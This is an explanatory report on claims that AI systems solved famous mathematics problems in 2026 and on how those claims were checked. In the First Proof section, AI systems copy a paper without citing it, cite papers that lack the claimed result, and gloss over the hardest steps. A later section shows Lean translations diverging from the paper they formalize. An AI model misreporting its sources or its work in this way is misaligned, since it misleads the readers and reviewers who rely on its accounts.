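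The referees complained that the AI systems tended to write out routine steps in great detail and hurry over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result. The systems' worst failures were in crediting earlier work. Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz of Brown University and resembled one he had already solved in print. Three systems solved it by adapting his earlier proof. One followed parts of his paper line by line, down to the labels T, B, D and H, and never cited it. The organisers wrote that they would have flagged such a solution from a person as plagiarism. Bubeck and Mehtaab Sawhney, by then also at OpenAI, represented the company in the test.

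*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) calls First Proof an independent assessment. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the project unrestricted donations, but the refereeing was blind, so it is hard to see how the money could have affected the grades. The same paper says that some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and some level of quality. This is a useful template for claims of this kind because each "some" marks a detail to specify. First Proof specified nearly all of these details, which no company announcement of the period did.

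### The unit distance problem

The 1946 Erdős problem that OpenAI's model settled in May 2026 is the planar unit distance problem. Put n points on a flat surface. How many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a suitably scaled grid does better, with roughly

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total grows only slightly faster than n itself. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better. For any fixed exponent above 1, however close, n raised to that exponent would eventually exceed the number of pairs.

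OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. The proof didn't give a value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton showed that 0.014 works. The conjecture ruled out even an exponent as close to 1 as 1.014. The problem is still not fully solved, since the best upper limit, from 1984, has an exponent of 4/3.

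The model's construction came from algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the whole numbers. Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose additional symmetries produce more pairs of points at the same distance. Number theorists knew the theorems needed to show that such systems exist, but nobody had successfully applied them to this problem.

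Nine mathematicians checked and discussed the proof in a companion paper and gave a simpler version. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first autonomous AI result he found "exciting in itself", according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026). Bloom asked whether mathematicians now understood discrete geometry better and answered with "a moderated yes".

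OpenAI chose who saw the result before the announcement, and one of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, announced in July that he was leaving academia for a job at OpenAI. But anyone can read the published proof, and other mathematicians soon built on it, which is better evidence of its importance than any quotation in a press release. Bloom and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

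The model also seems to have done a large share of the work. Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails* reports that OpenAI's researchers gave the model the conjecture and "walked away", and Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes a straightforward query. People had selected the problem only in that it was part of a collection of Erdős problems they used for testing. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how many problems were in the collection or how many the model failed to solve.

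OpenAI described the result as the first time an AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a field of mathematics, and the evidence supports this. The company also predicted that the same abilities would be useful in biology, physics and medicine, and that AI was "about to start taking a very serious role in the creative parts of research". A proof about points in the plane is only indirect evidence for these predictions.

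### The Jacobian conjecture

A publicly available model disproved the next famous conjecture. On 19 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, was using Claude Fable 5 to work on the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. He announced the result on X in a post that Monash Lens used as its headline, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

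The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or squeezes space near each point. If it is never zero, the map is reversible locally, meaning that two different points very close together can't land in the same place. The conjecture said that the map must then be reversible everywhere. Fable's counterexample takes three numbers, x, y and z, and returns these three:

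(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A reader can confirm the shared output by hand. At the second point, xy = −3/2, so the first expression is (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are zero.

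Few important results are this easy to check. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the map by 20 July in Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). Other people posted Lean checks the same day.

A brute-force search for the map would almost certainly have failed. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), posted on his blog on 21 July, Tao worked out that a map of this kind has to satisfy about 1,299 equations, while a typical polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

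Tao also explained why the map works. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. But if you change a pair slightly, you can still tell which factor was the linear one. Multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not everywhere, as a counterexample requires. The remaining work is to reduce the problem to three dimensions, and Tao wrote that he had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for why one step of this reduction succeeds.

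The conjecture is still open in two dimensions. The AI's contribution is also less certain than the result. Alpöge's announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question, and Fable with work that led to the map. Readers can't tell from the formula how much the two men steered the model, which matters when judging a prediction that AI will make discoveries on its own.

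### OpenAI's ten results

On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. The first version of OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean.

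| Topic | The question in plain terms | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing | How much of a high-dimensional space can equal balls fill? | A tighter upper limit |
| Codes | How many code words can there be if any two must differ in a given number of places? | Exponentially better limits |
| Non-sofic groups | Can simpler groups closely imitate every group? | No |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | Does a related algebraic object identify every group in a certain class? | No |
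| Arithmetic circuits | How many additions and multiplications does it take to compute the permanent, a number calculated from a square table? | A higher minimum |
| Quantum parallel repetition | Do the players' chances of winning many rounds of a quantum game at once fall exponentially? | Yes, for two-player games |
| Closest vector problem | How hard is it to find the lattice point nearest to a given point? | Even approximating the answer is hard |
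| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | How big can a convex shape be if its centre of mass is the only lattice point inside it? | The maximum in every dimension |
| Multicolor Ramsey numbers (Erdős #183) | How big can a network get before any colouring of its links must contain a triangle of one colour? | The size grows faster than exponentially with the number of colours |
| Extremal graph theory (Erdős #146 and #180) | How many links can a network have without containing certain patterns? | Two of Erdős's problems resolved |

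The third and fourth results attracted particular attention. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. SiliconANGLE (2026) explains that every group examined had been sofic, but nobody could prove that all groups were. Astra constructed one that isn't. Connes's 1980 conjecture was a separate question, though Harvey's summary presents them as one. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that the sphere-packing result was the first improvement to the general upper limit since 1978, and that Bubeck called the results "beautiful".

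Within days, specialists who had read the nearly 250 pages objected. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper he had written with a collaborator, and that OpenAI had presented that argument as its own. He accused the company of deliberately "running roughshod" over other people's work and said this "points to research misconduct", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

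Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, objected instead to the suggestion that people had been stuck before the non-sofic result, because he and his colleagues found that its key step combined ideas in papers from 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit those ideas in the paper itself, and blamed the company's "big PR machine" for the suggestion. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called Astra's argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

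OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. It promised "small updates" to the paper and changed the sentence about a decade without progress.

The reply didn't address Miller's complaint, which was about credit. A proof can be correct and still take its main idea from someone else without saying so, so the Lean proofs are no defense here either. The headline's "experts say" is also too broad, since Miller is the only person in the article who uses the word "misconduct", and he is an injured party making an accusation, not an investigator reporting a finding. His claim that the omission was deliberate is the hardest part to support. First Proof had shown in June that models omit the sources of their ideas without being told to. That makes an innocent explanation more likely, but it also means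 that OpenAI knew about the problem and should have checked.

The dispute does not overturn the results, although two are less original than they first appeared. Henry Yuen, who had proved a weaker version of the quantum result in 2016, wrote that Astra's proof started where his paper left off and got past the limits of his method. He had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem a month earlier without much progress. He presumed the proof was correct but didn't yet understand why anyone would have thought of the approach.

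It's harder to say how much better Astra was than models already available. OpenAI said finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000, a figure that excludes failures, and its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success. thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Alpöge then gave the same ten problems to Fable, which he said solved five within a day with a generic prompt and no internet access. The two models seem to have found basically the same argument only for Ehrhart's conjecture.

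Gary Marcus took this as proof that OpenAI had fooled people by not including a control group. He was right that OpenAI should have tested an older model on the same problems. But Alpöge had an advantage that OpenAI lacked, because he knew that an AI had already solved all ten, and choosing problems that can be solved is a large part of research. Alpöge also works for a competitor. Still, if his report is right, a model available outside the laboratories could solve at least half of the ten.

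### Checks before believing the next announcement

A literature search is the easiest check, and it would have prevented both Weil's post and Barreto's first one. After the mistake over #333, Barreto asked everyone on the site to search harder and admitted he had "fallen for this twice now". The August dispute is a reason to search for the method as well as the theorem. Nobody had proved Astra's sphere-packing bound before, so a search for the statement would have found nothing, but a specialist looking for the central argument could have found Miller's paper.

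It also helps to ask whoever keeps the list. Bloom could have told Weil in one message what "open" meant, though he can't know every old paper, as #333 showed. For problems that aren't on a list, the person to ask is whoever last did serious work on them. OpenAI sent Yuen a draft only a couple of days before the announcement, and he hadn't had time to look at it.

The prompts show how much a person contributed. First Proof published the prompt OpenAI supplied for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which asks for a complete and rigorous proof and contains no mathematical hints. Barreto and Price had found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was. Barreto called this "gaslighting". It encourages the model but gives it no ideas, so the model still deserves credit for the proof. OpenAI released the model's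 narration of its reasoning with Astra's results, but Alpöge noticed that the announcement included little about prompting.

Finally, an expert outside the company has to read the proof. Bloom says that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages in which an AI wrote the proof, checked it and drafted the text, and "no human has read it, and no human is going to read it". Good results get read quickly. Another user caught the error in #333 within hours, Bloom corrected Weil almost at once, and objections to Astra's papers were in print within about a week, so anyone who had waited a week before repeating these claims would have avoided all three mistakes.

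## Checking the mathematics claims made since September 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Comparable claims followed in October and November. These proofs take longer to check than the earlier ones because the shortest major one fills a 166-page paper and the longest is 17 million lines of code.

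### The four versions of the prize problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force, such as gravity. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side is the sum of the forces on it. The last condition means the fluid can't be compressed.

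Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalized sense. He couldn't show whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity, or blowup. A singularity would mean that the equations stop describing the fluid, but it would have no immediate practical consequences, because real fluids consist of molecules and can't move infinitely fast.

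The Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem asks for a proof of any one of four statements. Under A and B, the fluid's motion stays smooth if there is no outside force. Under C and D, there is some smooth starting motion and some smooth force for which the motion does not stay smooth. A and C concern a fluid that fills all of space, while B and D concern a flow that repeats in space. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the model proved both C and D.

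Only statements C and D allow an outside force, so the proof of C doesn't refute A. OpenAI has not shown that a fluid can blow up without an outside force, but it has solved the problem on the terms that Clay set in 2000.

### The vortex and where the idea came from

Allowing a force seems to make the problem easy. Anyone can write down an incompressible motion that blows up, put it into the equations and work out what force it needs:

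f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

The motion is then automatically a solution. But as the speed becomes infinite, so do the terms on the right, and normally f does too, which means pushing the fluid infinitely hard. The prize problem requires f to stay smooth, so the enormous terms have to cancel almost perfectly until the moment of blowup.

OpenAI's solution is a vortex that forms in a fluid at rest, spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand. The centre shrinks as it speeds up, so the total energy stays finite. After the cancellation, only a smooth force remains.

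The strategy came from the Spanish mathematicians Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Most researchers had been using computers to simulate a blowup and then accounting for every possible numerical error. Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that doesn't use them in his 2021 dissertation, which Córdoba supervised. They build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and combine them into a solution that blows up. By 2023 the method worked for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth.

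The theorem is new, but people had already developed much of the approach. The remaining step was to produce a smooth force, and the AI systems did this. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote Clay's description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

### Ten thousand agents and the people directing them

OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August. On 1 September, staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones and a few other important problems. The model ran as many agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Some groups received statements A and B and others received C and D, so the staff did not tell the system which answer to expect.

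Staff also gave the agents easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of these in about 50 hours, proving that the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. After this result, staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with other groups. They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model when one became available.

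The successful group had about 10,000 agents and had received this kind of guidance. It found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

OpenAI says the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results. If so, its staff decided where to direct the effort but contributed no mathematics. The agents' share of the work was therefore large, though people intervened more than they had with the unit distance problem in May.

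The 88 hours understate the effort, because if all 10,000 agents had worked the whole time, they would have put in about a century of continuous work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives estimated the cost in the "millions of dollars". The agents produced about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) on all the problems, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost about $6.5 million.

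### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort was about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July. They had been following Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach for about a year with help from AI models. According to Scientific American, they proved on 15 August that the Euler equations can blow up. A week later they had a Lean proof and began work on a more readable version.

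On 31 August Alpöge posted "Augustus Mirabilis" on X. People at OpenAI took this to mean that Anthropic had solved a Millennium problem, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times also published as *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The people at OpenAI were mistaken, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Euler equations with a smooth force and had only an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes.

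Buckmaster published their results shortly before midnight on 7 September, earlier than planned, because OpenAI had heard about them. He apologised for one of the three papers, which he said "can only be described as AI slop". OpenAI made its announcement about 12 hours later.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's models, among others, and Buckmaster's statement appears to suggest that the company's researchers or agents benefited from their work. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the work before publication, and said nobody had accessed specific user data. It conceded that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but called this "unlikely". It also said the proofs differ significantly and that its Euler result needs no force. OpenAI recognizes Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority on the forced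 Euler equations.

Outsiders can check the claim that the proofs differ, which counts against simple copying, but not what data went into training. The shared strategy could have an innocent explanation, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published theirs and OpenAI's agents could read a copy of the internet. OpenAI says it did gain something from its rivals, because the rumour suggested that an AI could solve a problem of this size.

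Buckmaster also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The dispute is about conduct and doesn't affect the mathematics.

### The Lean proof and the paper differ

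In September, Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, said he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof, "certainly not on the human side". The paper is 166 pages long, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. Readers who believed the result were relying on the Lean proof, and many of them probably assumed it also covered the paper's argument.

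*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that a valid Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the informal proof it was translated from is correct. Its first example, from school algebra, is that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The researchers gave Astra a false proof of this, which factorized the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. That factorization is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1, whereas the polynomial is 1. Astra found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the code might conclude that the original argument was right.

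They then found two places where OpenAI's Lean code departs from its paper. The first is estimate 8.19, which limits how rough the solution of a certain equation can be. According to the paper, controlling the solution's first m derivatives requires m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5, so it is weaker. The extra derivative is needed because the Lean proof adds up terms that shrink like 1/k⁴, while the paper adds up terms that shrink like 1/k³.

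The second is a bound on the effect of pressure, which the paper uses to show that two solutions must be the same. The bound in the Lean version includes a quantity that the paper's doesn't, and is proved by a different argument. Neither bound can easily replace the other.

Such differences are likely whenever an AI translates a proof by trial and error. It revises its code until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem, and nothing in that process rewards it for following the paper. If a step in the paper is wrong, the AI has to replace it. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns the worst case, so people may still be able to compare a particular paper with its code.

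Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The extra derivative evidently doesn't invalidate the theorem, since the Lean proof includes it and is still complete. As of October 2026, the theorem had passed Lean's check, but the paper's own argument still needed ordinary peer review.

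Clay will take much longer to reach a verdict. Before it considers awarding a prize, its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. It could not consider Navier–Stokes before September 2028 even if a journal had published the proof the day it was announced, so its verdict can't help in judging a prediction about 2026. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

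### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the model that had solved Navier–Stokes. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* says that the release covered 372 problems, or about two manuscripts per problem. (It also mentions 700 pages, probably meaning 700 manuscripts.) Engadget describes the contents as "solutions and progress", which means that not all 372 problems were completely solved.

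Alpöge called the release "obviously the most significant moment in mathematical history". He works for a competitor of OpenAI and had just been in a public dispute with the company, so he had little reason to flatter it. Others criticised OpenAI for bypassing peer review.

About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. The others depend on arguments that the model wrote in ordinary mathematical language. The Next Web reported that OpenAI warned these arguments could contain errors. Three manuscripts were soon removed from the collection because of a sign error. Even one wrong sign can invalidate a proof, for example by making two large terms add when the proof needs them to cancel.

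Three of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4%, were known to contain errors. The true error rate may be higher, because specialists need weeks or months to read a difficult paper. If it stayed at 0.4%, it would be lower than most journals could hope for.

### Why the missing failures matter

OpenAI did not publish the model's failed attempts, so mathematicians can't estimate from the number of successes alone how likely the model is to solve the next problem they give it. Assuming it solved all 372 problems in the release, its success rate was 93% if it tried 400 problems, but under 2% if it tried 20,000.

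Tests with a fixed list of problems, such as Google DeepMind's and Epoch AI's tests on Erdős problems, do provide a success rate. Those rates were low. They can't be used to estimate OpenAI's missing rate, because the systems and problems were different, but they show that impressive successes can come with many failures.

OpenAI disclosed more than usual about its Navier–Stokes work. Its agents solved one of the six Millennium problems that were open. One in six would be an unfair estimate of their success rate, because staff moved agents off the other five problems before the agents had a comparable chance to solve them. OpenAI didn't name the "few other high-impact problems" it tried or report the results.

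Unreported failures also affect how far to trust a published proof that has no Lean version. Some failed attempts produce a wrong proof that looks right. Suppose 1% do. If a company tries 400 problems and solves 200, it will have about 2 wrong proofs among the 202 that look right. If it tries 10,000 and solves the same 200, it will have about 98 wrong proofs among 298, which is almost a third. A reader should be far more suspicious of the second collection, even though the same share of failures produced convincing wrong proofs in both cases.

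A Lean proof of the right statement removes this second worry, because a wrong argument would have almost no chance of passing Lean's check, however many attempts came before it. The failures also don't matter to someone who only wants to know whether an AI can make a discovery, since one success shows that it can.

OpenAI could supply most of the missing information by publishing the list of problems it tried. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that AGMAI, a mathematical advisory panel OpenAI created, has recommended that AI companies release information on how they choose problems.

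### Kakeya, the Exponential Time Hypothesis and Yang–Mills

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. For the mathematics result, it released the model's output and left other researchers to explain it. For the other two, it asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organize groups to study them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics* presents this as a response to the criticism of the earlier release.

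The mathematics result includes the Kakeya conjecture, which grew out of a puzzle about turning a needle around in as little space as possible. A set can contain a needle pointing in every direction and still have zero area. The conjecture says that the fractal dimension of such a set, another measure of its size, must equal that of the surrounding space. Mathematicians had proved this in up to three dimensions, and OpenAI claims to have proved it in any number of dimensions.

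The model's proof is of the local smoothing conjecture, which says roughly that a wave is smoother on average over a period of time than it may be at any single moment. The Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture both follow from it. News reports could therefore count three famous conjectures, but a mistake in the one proof could invalidate all three results. UA.News mentions a Lean proof for the computer science result but not for this one.

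The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. Given n statements that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them, the task is to decide whether all the conditions can hold at once. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods exist, but if the hypothesis is true, none can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. More precisely, there is a fixed number δ greater than zero such that every method needs at least about 2^(δn) steps in that case.

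OpenAI says its model found a method that beats every such bound as n grows. The method counts the solutions exactly, which also answers the original question of whether a puzzle has one. This would be a surprise, since most computer scientists believed the hypothesis. Hundreds of papers rely on it, and where they use it to argue that no faster method exists for some other task, the argument would no longer work.

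Even so, the new method may be useless in practice. A method that took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would refute the hypothesis, but with 1,000 statements it would need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far more than any computer could perform.

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis in 1999, are leading the review with Ryan Williams. They are well placed to judge whether the Lean proof refutes the hypothesis as they meant it. The formal statement must define how many steps a method takes, and a small mistake in that definition could make an impossible method look fast.

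The physics claim is the hardest to assess, because the proof isn't public. Yang–Mills theory describes the forces between elementary particles, and physicists already use it successfully. To solve the Millennium problem, mathematicians must prove that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI claims to have proved that some Yang–Mills theories exist in four dimensions, including the one that describes the force inside atomic nuclei. The reported claim doesn't mention the mass gap, so even if it is correct, it doesn't appear to solve the whole Millennium problem.

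The proof is 1,147 pages long. A committee of five physicists, led by David Gross, is deciding what to do with it and "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it. That is a reasonable precaution, but it leaves everyone else without evidence for the announced result. Giving the committee early access also goes against the AGMAI panel's advice that companies should not give selected people priority access, which the panel said could lend those people's reputation to a result. Until the committee publishes the proof, a scorer should treat it as unverified.

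### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website. "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis," he wrote, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and many mathematicians consider it the most important open problem in their field. It is about the zeta function, which starts as the sum

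ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and extends to complex numbers s for which the sum itself has no finite value. The function is zero at the negative even numbers. Riemann's hypothesis says that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2.

These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers, and it is off by only 38,262. If the hypothesis is true, the error up to a large number x can't exceed √x · ln x / (8π), which is about 1.1 million when x is a trillion. This limit would also hold for numbers so large that no one could count the primes below them.

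Alpöge said the method also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and that he expected a further extension "with more time". The version in his Lean files covers the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function, but not the wider classes of functions that mathematicians sometimes include in the hypothesis.

Alpöge started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement about equations in a simpler number system. Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero many times over at each solution. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, so this limits the number of solutions. Counting repeated zeros requires calculus, which has no direct counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute in a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He says he is not an expert in the parts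 that Claude developed, and that his account of them "might make zero sense".

Alpöge published no paper and released only the Lean code, which has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Claude tried to write the proof in ordinary language, but the result ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of 'slop'".

### How others checked the Riemann proof

The people who develop Lean and its Mathlib library issued a joint statement the next day, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints. They wrote that they had "full confidence" in the proof and gave four reasons:

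- The statement is the definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end matches Mathlib's statement exactly.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

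Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is consistent. These proofs deal with the possibility that Claude had exploited an undiscovered flaw in Lean. People could also run the checkers on the exported proof without running any of Alpöge's code.

Some newspapers, including Mint in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reported that two separate groups had confirmed the result. The two groups work closely together and issued a single statement, so their confirmations were less independent than these reports suggest. Mathematicians who repeated the checks themselves provide better evidence of independent confirmation. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that one of them, Michael Rubinstein of the University of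 Waterloo, found no errors.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled every file, confirmed that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, and published a detailed log. The checker nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche accepted it in just over three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). A third checker, lean4lean, initially stopped on five files because they exceeded its step limit, but accepted them once he raised the limit.

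*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that Sutherland's run of the full export through Lean's own kernel was still unfinished on 22 November. The joint statement had already listed that kernel among the checkers that accepted the proof, so someone else had presumably completed such a run. With so many checkers in agreement, the proof is very unlikely to be wrong.

The same day, Clay's website still listed the problem as "Unsolved", according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Clay's rules don't let it consider a prize until at least two years after publication, so the listing isn't a sign of doubt.

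Claude's share of the work is much less certain than the theorem. Alpöge says he steered the research towards the right setting and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He hasn't revealed his prompts or how much computing power he used, and the announcement didn't specify the version of Claude. He says Claude compiled the note's timeline, which runs from 6 October to 16 November. This account comes entirely from Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, who published it the day after the company's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and said a cynical reading of it would be false. Claude did not solve the problem alone, because Alpöge had been preparing to work on it since he was a student.

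### Where each claim stood

The table applies the four measures of a discovery to each claim. The last column gives the date of the evidence, and a later check could change any entry.

| Claim | Correct? | New? | AI's share | Importance | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Euler equations (Buckmaster and Alpöge, 7 September) | Yes, by Lean | New theorem; strategy from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | Shared with two mathematicians; split unclear | High | September 2026 |
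| Unforced Euler equations (OpenAI, 8 September) | Lean proof released; paper needs review | Apparently | Large, by OpenAI's account | High | October 2026 |
| Navier–Stokes, C and D (OpenAI, 8 September) | Theorem yes, by Lean; paper needs review | New theorem; strategy from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | Large, with staff redirecting the agents | Very high | October 2026 |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI, 6 October) | About 42% of main results formalized | Unknown for most | Unknown | Varies | October 2026 |
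| Local smoothing, with Kakeya (OpenAI, 26 October) | Unconfirmed | Apparently | Unknown | Very high if correct | October 2026 |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false (OpenAI, 26 October) | Lean proof released; experts reviewing it | Apparently | Unknown | Very high if correct | October 2026 |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theories (OpenAI, 26 October) | Unconfirmed; proof withheld | Unknown | Unknown | Very high if correct | October 2026 |
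| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge, 20 November) | Yes, by several independent checkers | New theorem; nobody has yet placed the method | Large, by Alpöge's account | Very high | 22 November 2026 |

### A correct proof that nobody understands

Mathematicians can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Many results in number theory assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Those that need only the version Alpöge proved no longer depend on that assumption, whether or not their authors have read his code.

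Mathematicians normally also learn from a proof why something is true, which can help them solve other problems. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be "something like a Rosetta Stone" connecting different branches of mathematics, but only if people understood it. So far they don't understand the argument, which Alpöge says he is presenting "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

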